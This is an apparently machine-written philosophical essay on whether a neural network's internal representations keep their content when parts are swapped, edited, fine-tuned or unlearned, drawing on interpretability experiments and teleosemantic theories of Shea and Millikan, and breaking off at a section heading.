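# Whether a neural network's internal representations keep their content when its parts are gradually replaced

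## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour depends on large arrays of numbers set during training. A running network passes through internal states. Researchers usually call these states representations, which implies that they stand for something, such as a country or a part of speech. After training, people also alter networks by swapping in components that need less computation, rewriting single facts, training the network further for a new task, or trying to make it forget material. The question is whether a state that stood for something before such changes still stands for it afterwards. Answering it requires experiments on networks and some view of what makes an internal state stand for anything, which philosophers have debated for decades without agreeing.

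### A state that leads to "Warsaw"

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, asked GPT-2 Medium, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, for the capital of Poland and tracked how its prediction changed from layer to layer. GPT-2 Medium is a transformer, a type of model that splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token's list separately. Each module adds its output to the list, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, a final component turns the residual stream into probabilities for the next token. Merullo and colleagues applied this component after each layer to see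 which word the model would produce if processing stopped there. At layer 18 the top word was "Poland". After the feed-forward module of layer 19 added its output, the top word was "Warsaw".

They then tested whether the update performs this step. They saved it, substituted it for the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23, and had the network continue a meaningless string that repeated "table mug free China". "Beijing" became the top word, though nothing in the string concerned capitals. Across all the countries they tried, the right capital rose on average from about tenth place to about third, but it became the top word in only 21.3% of cases, and in about 37% the update had no real effect. The update can therefore perform the step, but unreliably. GPT-2 Medium is also tiny by current standards, so the example illustrates the parts involved but isn't evidence about how today's models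 recall capitals.

The numbers inside the modules are the network's weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the network answers questions. The numbers in the stream are activations, which exist only while the network processes a particular input. Engineers alter weights, but the states that seem to stand for things are mostly activations. Even an unaltered network produces the Poland state anew each time somebody asks about Poland, though its disposition to produce and use that state lasts.

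### Network, vehicle and content

Now suppose that engineers change the parts of this network one after another, until few of the original weights remain. Plutarch's Ship of Theseus raises the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship once all its decaying planks have been replaced. In *Network of Theseus (like the ship)*, Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025) named a method of converting networks part by part after this puzzle. Applied to the Warsaw case, Plutarch's puzzle is whether the whole network is still the same network. One can also ask whether the state at layer 18 is still the same state, and whether it still stands for Poland.

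Philosophers distinguish the last two as vehicle and content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical item that does the representing, here a pattern of activations. The content is what the vehicle represents, and it determines when the vehicle is accurate and when it misrepresents. Machine-learning researchers often blur the two. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises the use of "feature" sometimes for a component of the model and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Even when "feature" refers to a vehicle, its meaning varies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists, among other things, single neurons, directions in activation space, parts of circuits, and the elements of a dictionary of directions that an auxiliary network learns from the activations.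 "Direction" is meant geometrically. A list of a thousand numbers is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and much current work relies on the hypothesis that a network stores a feature as a direction in that space, with many features on directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

Two small cases show that the three answers can come apart. In the first, the vehicle changes and the content apparently does not. Let $x$ be the activations that enter a feed-forward module, and let the module compute $F(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x)$, where $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ are matrices of weights and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Choose a rotation $Q$ (strictly, an orthogonal matrix, so that $Q^\top Q = I$). Replace $W_{in}$ with $W_{in}Q^\top$ and $W_{out}$ with $QW_{out}$, and give the new module the rotated activations $Qx$:

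$$QW_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}Q^\top Qx) = QW_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x) = QF(x).$$

The first matrix cancels the rotation before the nonlinear step, and the second restores it. Adding the result to the stream gives $Q(x + F(x))$, which is the old stream, rotated. Treating the attention modules and the two ends of the network in the same way leaves the outputs unchanged for every possible input, as *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves for a common transformer design. Engineers do this to real models. For example, *QuaRot* (2024) rotates activations so that the model can run on four-bit numbers. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one restriction. Some transformers, including GPT-2, subtract the average from each list of activations, which singles out one direction in the space, so one must first rewrite the network in an equivalent form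 without that subtraction.

Someone looking for an unlicensed copy would count the rotated network as the same network, because it behaves identically and was derived from the original by a known calculation, even though almost all its weights differ. If a vehicle is a particular direction, the vehicle has changed, because the Poland state now points in a different direction and a tool built to find it in the old space will miss it. The content seems unchanged, since the same questions produce the state, every later layer uses it as before, and its distances from all the other states are the same. Only a theory that ties content to how these particular weights came about could imply otherwise.

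Rotation is one of several changes of this type. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that one can transform a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and compensate in the next layer's weights. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) finds that, in networks with more neurons than they need, two settings of the weights can compute the same function with very different hidden activations. However, according to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), under certain assumptions the final layers of two models with the same behaviour can differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. Ordinary training may even produce rotated vehicles on its own. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) puts forward the hypothesis that separately trained transformers of the same architecture match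 up to a rotation, as do successive stages of a single training run. The evidence comes from very small models and may not carry over to large ones.

In the second case, the vehicle stays the same but its use changes. The weights up to layer 18 are left alone, so a question about Poland produces exactly the same numbers there as before. The later layers are altered until they process those numbers as they used to process the numbers for Peru. The network now answers "Lima" when asked for Poland's capital and "Spanish" when asked for its language. One could say that the state now stands for Peru, or that it still stands for Poland and the later layers, its consumers, use it incorrectly.

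The case is invented, but Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives an everyday analogue. Someone who lines up a map of Toronto with a compass will reliably arrive, while someone who holds the same map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Yetman thinks it obvious that both people have a map, which favours the view that the state still stands for Poland. The analogy is limited, because a map has a maker and printed conventions that fix what its lines stand for no matter who is holding it. The state at layer 18 has no such conventions. If anything fixes what it stands for, it is either the training that produced the state or the layers that use it, and in the Peru case those two conflict.

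### Why correlation is not enough

An obvious way to find out what a state represents is to see what it correlates with. The standard tool is the probe, a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Researchers collect activations for many inputs, label each input (noun or verb, Poland or Peru), train the probe on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. If it does well on the rest, the activations carry information about the property. This information is written $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$, the uncertainty about the property $Z$ minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activations $h$. A probe's average error is an upper bound on the second term, so a good probe guarantees a minimum amount of information.

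Information in this sense is easy to come by. Tree rings, for example, carry information about the age of the tree. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that an artificial system's states can likewise carry a great deal of information about a variable without any of them representing it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, add that a system may contain information that is relevant to its goals and easy to decode, but that has no effect on what the system does. They also describe a person who puts on glasses that flip the image and then reaches left for things on the right. The statistical link between the scene and the person's visual states is as strong as before, so a theory based only on that link gives no grounds for calling the states wrong.

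The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form, the disjunction problem. It arises for the crude theory that a state represents whatever always causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who glimpses a small fox and believes that there is a cat. We want to say that she is mistaken. But if small foxes sometimes cause the state, the crude theory implies that its content was "cat or small fox" all along, so Joan was right. The theory removes every apparent error by widening the content in this way. Similarly, if somebody describes Slovakia without naming it, and the network goes into its Poland state and answers "Warsaw", the theory implies that the state always stood for Poland or Slovakia-under-that-description.

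Because of this, we can't ask about replacement in terms of correlation alone. A new component will usually change, at least slightly, which inputs cause a state. If the state's content always changed to match its causes, no replacement could make the state inaccurate. We can say that a network has started to confuse Slovakia with Poland only if the state's content stays fixed while its causes change.

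Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, also stress that causation alone does not determine what a state represents. A dog causes a brain state through a chain that includes the reflected light and the image on the retina, and causation does not single out the dog from the rest of the chain. A language model has such a chain too, with the country Poland at one end and the word "Poland" much nearer the network. So even somebody who is sure that the state at layer 18 has a content must decide whether it is text-directed, meaning about patterns of words, or world-directed, meaning about the country. Landau and Keren likewise argue that a similarity in how two networks organise their states does not show what the states of either one represent.

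### Conditions on representation, and where content might come from

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input rather than merely correlate with it. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property on a given input. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks that different theories can adapt, and does not claim they amount to a definition.

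Probes can establish the first condition, but the second needs an intervention, in which researchers deliberately change an internal state to see what the change causes downstream. They may erase part of the state, add a direction to it, or copy in activations from another run, as Merullo and colleagues did with their saved update. Harding would change an activation so that it carries less information about the property, leave it otherwise as it was, and check whether the system does its task worse. Leaving the rest of the activation intact is difficult because the same activations carry information about many properties. Removing the information is also difficult, because an activation is informative only relative to some way of decoding it, and nobody knows how the later layers decode it. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. The change should leave every successful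 probe less certain about the property, provided that the probe is a plausible model of what the later layers do. Which probes are plausible depends on the later layers, so when engineers replace those layers, they have to repeat the test of use even if the state itself has not changed.

For the third condition, Harding imagines a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. In that case, it failed because some activation led the later layers to process the sentence as though it had a property it lacks.

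Yetman would drop this condition. He requires that a state carry information, that the system be able to exploit it, that doing so enable robust behaviour related to the feature in question, and that the state play a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He leaves out error because, he argues, accuracy and success don't always go together. For example, a map that gets only the highways right will still serve a driver who keeps to them. He is right that a wrong state need not produce a wrong answer, and this is a reason not to use misrepresentation to explain failure. But states still need conditions under which they are wrong. Without them, there would be no fact about whether the Poland state, after a replacement, is an accurate state with a new content or an inaccurate one with the old.

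Harding takes the task and the property as given and asks whether a state represents that property. A further question is what gives the state this content. One family of answers, teleosemantics, makes history central. On these theories, content depends on functions, meaning what a state, or the mechanisms that produce or use it, is supposed to do. Most defenders understand a function as an effect that explains, through past selection or learning, why the item is there. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because hearts persisted by pumping blood, and a damaged heart still has that function even when it fails to perform it. The crude causal theory left no room for such failure. If training preserved the Poland state because it helped to produce correct continuations of text about Poland, then the state has that function and performs it badly when it occurs for Slovakia. Such a theory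 must first settle whether training can confer functions in this way, and whether a replacement part inherits them.

### Four ways to replace a part

A replacement step is a single change in which engineers swap, rewrite or retrain part of a network and leave the rest as it was. These steps differ in what engineers change, how they change it, and what they count as success.

An equivalent swap replaces a component with a new one that is meant to do the same work. For example, Subramaniam and colleagues replaced the attention modules of GPT-2 with recurrent layers, an older design that processes a text one token after another. They trained each new part to produce activations similar to those of the part it replaced, while keeping the layers not yet replaced frozen. The training loss was one minus a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. A swap succeeds if the activations match and the finished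 network performs about as well as the original. This standard applies directly to internal states, whereas engineers mostly judge the other steps by the network's outputs. After the last swap, Subramaniam and colleagues trained the whole converted network on its task, so any state that remained had survived both a swap and a round of ordinary training. The rotation described earlier is the extreme case of a swap, with an exact match and no training.

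An edit is meant to change a single stored fact, for example so that the network answers "Kraków" when asked for Poland's capital. Engineers typically pick one or a few modules that seem to supply the old answer and calculate a change to their weights that produces the new one. The edit succeeds if the network also gives the new answer when the question is reworded, and still answers "Berlin" when asked for Germany's capital.

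Fine-tuning is further training on new material, in which each update adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on that material. In Harding's example, engineers take BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, attach a small classifier to its last layer, and train both together on sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Unless the engineers freeze some of the layers, this can change every weight a little, so it fits the definition of a replacement step only loosely. The engineers judge the result by its performance on the new task, a standard that doesn't require the old internal states either to survive or to disappear.

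Unlearning is meant to remove something from a network, such as private data or dangerous knowledge. Engineers usually train the network further so that it gets worse on the unwanted material but stays as good as it was on everything else. Under a more demanding standard, the network must behave as if it had never been trained on the material. If the target were Poland's capital, the network could stop answering "Warsaw" because the state at layer 18 no longer forms, or because the state forms as before but the later layers no longer respond to it. An observer could not tell which had happened from the answers alone.

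## How training can give an internal state content

Whether the Poland state keeps its content through a replacement depends on what that content was. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków tomorrow. An unaltered network would still answer "Warsaw", which would be false but would still be a good prediction of nearly everything people have written about the country. Editing the network to answer "Kraków" would correct an error if its states are about Poland, but would introduce one if they are about patterns of words. Defenders of teleosemantics would decide which the states are about by looking at what training reinforced. They therefore need to show that training is the kind of history that gives states content, and then work out which content it gives them.

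### From feedback to content

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) develops a version of teleosemantics in which learning within a single system is enough to give its states content. He limits it mostly to states below the level of belief and conscious thought, such as those that guide a reaching arm. This limit makes the theory a natural candidate for networks, because it doesn't presuppose that they have minds.

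Shea begins with the outputs of a whole system and works out which of them count as its tasks. He builds on a 1973 formula by the philosopher Larry Wright, which counts any effect that explains why a thing is there as a function of it. The formula is too generous, because it gives a function to a small rock on a river bed that holds a larger rock in place above it, if doing so keeps the small rock where it is. Shea therefore counts only three stabilising processes, which make a disposition persist because of its results: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contribution to the survival of an individual organism. A network is not an organism, so the relevant process here is learning. In Shea's example, a person learns to press a different key for each of two pictures because correct presses earn points that she can exchange for money. She has the habit now because correct presses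 earned points in the past.

This account has to rely on past reinforcement. Almost any output would be reinforced in some circumstances, so a theory based on what would be reinforced would imply far too many functions. Future reinforcement also can't explain why a system does something now.

Shea adds that a task must be an outcome the system produces robustly, in response to different inputs and in different external conditions. A ball that shakes itself until it rolls to the bottom of a crater doesn't qualify, because it does the same thing whatever its situation. He calls an outcome a task function if the system produces it robustly and either a stabilising process or a designer is responsible for it.

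Content comes in when we explain how a system manages to perform its tasks. Shea illustrates this with a small machine that moves along a line and needs to recharge at a power source. One internal register, $r$, varies with the machine's position. Another, $t$, changes at random from time to time and sends the machine to different places, until it happens to reach the power source and recharge, which fixes $t$ at its current value. The machine computes

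$$\delta = t - r$$

and sets the speed of its wheels according to $\delta$, so it stops where $\delta$ is zero. From then on it reaches the power source from any starting point, even if somebody pushes it off course. It succeeds because $r$ correlates with its position and $t$ with the location of the power source, so that the difference correlates with the distance left to travel. Those correlations explain the success, so they give the registers their contents. If noise disturbs $r$ and the machine stops in the wrong place, the explanation is that $r$ misrepresented its position.

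Shea then considers an accident that changes how $\delta$ is calculated, so that the machine reliably goes somewhere else. This is similar to replacing one part of a network. If the machine has been recharging at the old place, going to the new one is a failure, and $\delta$ now misrepresents the distance. If the machine had instead formed by chance just before the accident and had never recharged, nothing would make the old place the right one.

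The registers correlate with many other things too. If a lamp stands at one end of the workbench, $r$ also correlates with the brightness of the light. But that correlation helps explain how the machine finds the power source only if we add that brightness varies with position. Shea excludes such indirect correlations. On his account, a state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its tasks, meaning that the explanation doesn't need a further correlation between that condition and something else. For example, he considers the cells that trigger a frog's tongue. They correlate with little black things, but this helped frogs survive only because little black things were usually food. The correlation with food explains the frogs' success directly, so the cells represent food.

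The test does not always identify a single content. Nothing in the machine's history distinguishes "the location of a power source" from "the location of something worth reaching", and Shea accepts that its content is indeterminate between them.

Shea's account develops an idea of the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a state inside an animal correlates with whether a peanut is on the left or the right. The animal gets the peanut when it reaches to the correct side, and through this conditioning the state comes to control the reaching. For Dretske, the correlation is a structuring cause of the later behaviour, because it explains why the state now controls the reaching. The state already indicates where the peanut is before learning, and learning gives it the function of doing so. Shea accepts this explanation of the peanut case but doesn't require the correlation to exist before learning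 begins, and he allows stabilising processes other than conditioning.

A network starts with random weights, so before training it probably has no state that reliably indicates Poland. Training builds that state and the layers that use it at the same time, so there is no existing indicator to recruit. One could still defend Dretske by breaking training into small steps. At each step, later layers come to rely a little more on whatever weak correlation the earlier layers already provide. Dretske's earlier theory is harder to apply to networks. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), it ties what a state represents to the information the state carries at the end of the relevant learning period. Engineers can resume a network's training whenever they like, so it isn't clear when that period ends.

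### Does gradient descent qualify?

Networks learn by gradient descent. In pre-training, the first phase, the network processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. For each weight $w$, the training program calculates how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

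$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

The formula does not compare rival networks, which is a problem for the view that functions require selection among variants. The philosopher Justin Garson holds that an item can acquire a function without reproducing, through differential retention, which means outlasting other members of a population because of something it does. But this still requires a population, and a single network whose weights change gradually is not obviously one.

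Another candidate population is the set of designs and versions of a model that engineers compare, keeping the ones that work best. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) mentions such design choices as a reason to think that models undergo selection at least to the extent that other artefacts do. But choosing between whole models is too coarse to explain why one of them contains a Poland state. The connections inside a network are a better candidate. Training strengthens those that help to reduce the loss, and many training recipes also shrink all the weights slightly at every step, so a connection that does nothing useful tends to fade. This resembles differential retention. However, a connection changes continuously instead of surviving or disappearing, so one would have to say how much it can change and still count as the item that training retained.

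Shea's account avoids this problem because learning can stabilise an individual system's behaviour whether or not there are others like it. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on this point. In 2023 they were less sure that training involves the relevant kind of selection than that it involves something like learning, but they said that learning alone may be enough.

It remains open whether gradient descent is learning from feedback in Shea's sense. He leaves it to the behavioural sciences to define that category and draws his examples from people and animals, whose actions have results that then shape what they do. In pre-training, the network's prediction has no effect on its surroundings. The program compares the prediction with existing text, calculates how small changes to the weights would affect the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. It does not try out the altered network before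 making the change.

These differences don't seem serious enough to disqualify it. The calculation starts from an error that the network actually made, and Shea allows behaviour to be shaped by near misses and the bad results of failure as well as by outright success. More importantly, a trained disposition has been through many updates. If a way of handling text about Poland had kept producing bad predictions, later updates would have altered it, so it is still there at the end of training partly because it produced good ones. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise conclude that language model training meets the requirement for a selective process.

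Some features of a trained network may have no function. If a weight makes no difference to the loss, its derivative is zero and the formula doesn't change it, so a feature may persist only because nothing removed it. A state that a probe can find might be one of these features. To show that training stabilised the state because of its effects, researchers would have to show at least that the state contributed to good predictions during training. Intervening on the finished network shows only what the state does after training.

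Design can also give things functions. Shea includes it in his definition because a person can build a machine to produce an outcome that no learning would reinforce, such as a robot that finds a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up. People build language models to continue text and answer questions, so a whole model may have functions of this kind. It is less clear whether its parts do, since nobody planned the Poland state and nobody knows it is there until somebody looks for it. Hurshman (2024) raised the general question of whether opaque algorithms have functions. One could say that the state has a deployment function, meaning a function it has because it contributes to what people design, deploy or use the model for. A deployment function is less secure than one that comes from training, because the owners could remove it by using the model for something else, without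 changing any weights. Shea also sets design aside when he explains where content ultimately comes from, since a designer's intentions already have content.

### What pre-training makes a state about

Even if training can give internal states functions, they may be the wrong functions for representing a country. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how lists of numbers that a program manipulates by arithmetic can refer to things in the world without getting their meaning from the people who interpret them. They call this the vector grounding problem, and illustrate it with a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. An octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers each of them convincingly. It has never seen the coconuts that the messages mention, and its replies seem to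 mean nothing apart from what the castaways read into them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state refers only if it carries information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training selected it because carrying that information helped the system. Their formulation requires the state itself to have this history, which makes it stricter than Shea's account in a way that matters for replacement. For Shea, the history belongs to the task of the whole system, and a part gets its content by helping to explain how the system performs that task.

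Coelho Mollo and Millière think that text easily supplies the information, because people write in response to the world and their writing reflects it. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, which they can think about despite knowing of it only from what others have told them. The function is harder to account for. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from any ultimate functions it serves by doing so. They concede that the proximate function seems inadequate on its own, because whether a prediction succeeds depends only on which token comes next.

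Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, accepts the consequence for a simpler type of model. A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands in for a word. Umeå University's announcement of a talk by Mallory names Word2Vec, an algorithm from 2013, as the starting point for applying teleosemantics to language models, partly because it has no attention and no fine-tuning to complicate matters. In one form of Word2Vec, the program learns an embedding $v_w$ for each word $w$ and a second list $u_c$ for each word $c$ that might occur nearby. It then predicts the neighbours of $w$ by

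$$P(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(u_c \cdot v_w)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(u_{c'} \cdot v_w)}.$$

The embedding does its job when the words with high predicted probabilities tend to occur near $w$. Mallory uses a consumer-based theory, on which a representation's content depends on what uses it. Here the consumer is the part of the network that makes these predictions. He concludes that an embedding describes the contexts in which its word appears. The embedding of "Poland" would then be about the word rather than the country. He also classes embeddings as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which both describe a situation and direct a response to it.

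Shea's case for text-directed content is strong for Word2Vec, which is trained only to predict neighbouring words. It doesn't settle the question for transformers, which can respond to a whole passage, but his test appears to favour text there too, at least at first. The Poland state helps the network to predict "Warsaw" because it correlates with passages after which "Warsaw" tends to come next. The state's correlation with the country itself explains the same success only if we add that people who write about Poland usually name its capital correctly, which is the kind of further correlation that Shea excludes.

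Someone who favours world-directed content can reply that this explanation is too piecemeal. The network may answer correctly in several languages and for sentences that nobody has written before, and those sentences share one subject, Poland. Shea argues that attributing content can be justified because it groups different inputs under one distant property, as when an animal uses both light and sound to track distance. But the grouping doesn't require the state to represent the country itself. We could also say that it represents what a passage is about, which is still a fact about text, though a more abstract one than which words occur together.

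*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about pre-trained language models as a whole. It argues that their states represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words tend to appear together, because that is the content their history of selection supports. Coelho Mollo and Millière partly agree. They argue only tentatively that pre-training alone can give states content about the world, and mainly for narrow domains with strict rules.

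The main example comes from board games. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The experimenters also altered the activations to see whether the predicted moves would change. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude from research of this kind that such models can encode the board in a way that affects their outputs. On this argument, training preserved the internal states that track the board because tracking it helps to predict the next move.

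Othello-GPT is now an old and very small model, but the philosophical difficulty doesn't depend on its size. In Othello, the list of moves and the rules together fix the position of every piece. A state that tracks whether a square is black therefore also tracks a complicated property of the list, because in a correct record of a game the square is black exactly when the list has that property. This is much like Shea's case, where the history fits both "power source" and "something worth reaching". Texts about Poland are different in this respect because they can be false. Most of what a language model learns about lacks the features that make the board-game case so favourable to world-directed content.

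Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) also considered learning from examples within a prompt. If a user gives a model the names and numerical codes of several colours and then asks for the code of another, the right answer depends on the colour. They suggested that the model thereby acquires a function beyond predicting text. No weights change, and the function would last only as long as the prompt. The suggestion assumes that this process is real learning, and in support they cite work that likens it to gradient descent. Even if one accepts that, the examples may only activate an ability that pre-training had already produced, in which case pre-training would determine the content.

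### What human ratings add

Coelho Mollo and Millière's more confident argument concerns preference fine-tuning, which companies use to make a language model more helpful and accurate. In the standard method, the model produces several answers to a question, and people rank them by criteria that typically include truthfulness. Engineers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would rank any answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Whether an answer to a factual question is truthful depends on the facts, so Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives the model the ultimate function of producing true statements, and gives some of its states the function of carrying information about the world. If the model later produces a false statement, it has failed to perform its function of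 producing true ones, and misrepresentation requires this kind of failure.

This method is also closer to selection among variants than pre-training is, because it makes high-scoring answers more likely and others less likely. But the scores depend on what raters think. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that fine-tuning redirects a model's states towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings, and that the states still do not represent the world itself.

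The two views differ when raters are wrong. Suppose most raters believe Sydney is the capital of Australia and consistently prefer answers that say so, and the model learns to answer "Sydney". On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the model's function is to tell the truth and it has failed, so its state misrepresents Australia. They could add that frequent error is no objection, because prey animals often mistake harmless things for predators and their states still represent predators. On the opposing view, the state accurately represents what people believe.

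Shea's account again seems to support the more modest content. We can explain a person's habit in the key-pressing experiment by citing the points she earned, without explaining why points motivate her. By the same reasoning, a good score stabilised the answer "Sydney". Even when raters are right, the truth of an answer explains its score only because raters mostly believe what is true. Instructing raters to reward truth doesn't remove this dependence on their beliefs, though it does give the company's engineers grounds to call "Sydney" a failure. The function it failed to perform would again be a deployment function, which would come from the engineers' intentions.

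The best reply is that the same reasoning would also apply to people. A child may learn the capitals of distant countries entirely from a teacher's marks. If ratings make a model's states be about the raters' beliefs, then marks should make the child's thoughts be about the teacher's beliefs, which hardly anyone would accept. The comparison has some force but isn't exact. The child has also learned from dealing with cups, doors and other people, where her mistakes have consequences whatever the teacher believes, and she may use that wider competence when thinking about distant countries. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that language models depend on human mediation for everything, and call this a substantial difference from the biological case.

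Cojocariu (2026) bases his objection on that difference in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*. He argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that cannot speak, whose ancestors survived by feeding and fleeing successfully. Training instead selects language models for producing adequate language. In his view, any connection with the world in this history belongs to the raters, and the model has it only through them. He also holds that no test conducted in language could distinguish a model whose states really connect with the world from one that has only mastered language.

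Coelho Mollo and Millière have an answer to the charge that a model's meaning is borrowed. They ask whether a model's states have meaning that doesn't depend on somebody's interpretation, and a state can have such meaning even if it acquired it through other people, as most people's thoughts about uranium do. However, this answer works better for information than for function. It is uncontroversial that information can pass through many people, but Cojocariu's point is that the process that shaped the model responded only to language. His claim about tests is less damaging to teleosemantics, because the theory assigns content based on how a state came about and what it does. Researchers can study both without relying on how good the model's answers sound.

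Cojocariu's objection also rests partly on a view that many defenders of teleosemantics would reject. He thinks that grounding is something that living organisms achieve in experience, and that simple minds connect with their surroundings without representing them at all. Someone who accepts this has little need for a theory of what the states of simple minds represent, whether or not it extends to machines. The argument about raters does not depend on this view.

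It applies less well to systems that act. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent models for controlling robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which developers train on combinations of images, language, the robot's body positions and records of its movements. They argue that training preserves at least some of these models' states because those states help to choose actions that bring about a certain result in the world. If a robot has to pick up a cup, its success depends on where the cup is. In their view, merely attaching a language model to a robot would not have this effect, because it would not change the history of the model's states. Training a model on images is not enough either if the training only rewards predicting more pixels.

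Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility of another option besides world-directed and text-directed content: networks may represent features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept. The state at layer 18 might then represent something that overlaps with Poland but isn't Poland, and researchers who label it "Poland" would misdescribe it even before anyone altered the network. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* adds that a state can support abilities that matter in the world without being about the world, and argues that this holds at least for understanding. Good performance therefore can't show which of these kinds of content a state has.

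Different parts of one system may also have got their contents in different ways. Many current systems combine a language model with memory, search and other tools, and Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that each component might have content because of its own history and role. Replacing a component then brings in a part with a different history.

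## How a replacement part can inherit the function of the part it replaces

Suppose engineers remove the feed-forward module of layer 19, whose output turned "Poland" into "Warsaw", and install a new one that has never processed a sentence. According to theories of selected function, functions come from past selection or learning. The new module has had no effects yet, so on these theories it seems to have no function, and its states seem to lack any content that depends on functions. But a heart that has just formed in an embryo has no past either, and hardly anyone doubts that it is for pumping blood. On these theories, the heart has that function because of what its ancestors did. The new module could have a function in the same way if something counts as its ancestor.

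### Copies, families and derived functions

The philosopher Ruth Millikan gave a detailed account of such ancestry in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984). She calls the functions it defines "proper functions", using "proper" in the old sense of "one's own". In *Biofunctions* (2021), she explains that she meant "biological" in the earlier book's title loosely, and that she always intended the definition to cover tools, words and customs as well as organs. Applying it to parts of a network is therefore consistent with its purpose.

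The account starts with reproduction, which *Meaning naturalised* (2019), a course handout on the book, breaks into three conditions: the copy and its model share some property, a law explains why they share it, and the causation runs from the model to the copy. Copying therefore depends on a counterfactual. If $B$ is a copy of a model $A$ with respect to a property $P$, and $P(A) = v$, then for a range of other values $v'$, had $P(A)$ been $v'$, $P(B)$ would have been $v'$ too. A photocopy meets this condition, because a typing error on the original page would also have appeared on the copy. Two photocopies of the same page resemble each other just as closely, but neither is a copy of the other, since a smudge on one would not appear on the other.

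Items that share a property because of repeated copying from the same model form what Millikan calls a first-order reproductively established family. Genes form such families, and so do words, which speakers pick up from one another. Hearts do not, because they aren't copied from other hearts. If disease scars a woman's heart before she has children, her children's hearts don't have the scar. She passes on copies of her genes, which have the function of building hearts. Hearts therefore form a higher-order family, a set of similar items that members of another family have the function of producing and produce in the usual way. The products of a single device can also form a higher-order family if the device has the function of making later products match earlier ones.

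A member of a family has a function only if earlier members had some effect because of a property they shared, and this helps to explain why the family survived and the present member exists. Millikan adds that the property must have correlated with the effect in a set that also included things without the property, which amounts to requiring selection over actual competitors. A malformed member can still have the function. For example, a mispronounced word can keep the function of the lineage the speaker copied it from, and a deaf ear is still for hearing. A normal member may also fail to perform its function because the conditions that helped its ancestors succeed are missing.

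Functions of this kind are direct. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) also describes derived functions. An item has a derived function when an earlier device has the function of bringing about some result and normally does so by producing an item like this one. For example, a cuttlefish has a mechanism that matches its skin to the seabed. On the tiled floor of an aquarium, the mechanism may produce a pattern that no cuttlefish has had before. The pattern has no ancestors, but it still has the function of hiding the animal, because that is what the mechanism is for. Millikan holds that human intentions also have functions, so an artefact made for a new purpose gets a derived function from its maker's intention. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that every selected-function theory needs this part of the account, and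 that critics have misunderstood it if they think Millikan can't give functions to traits that first appear during an individual's lifetime.

### Livers, legs and brake pads

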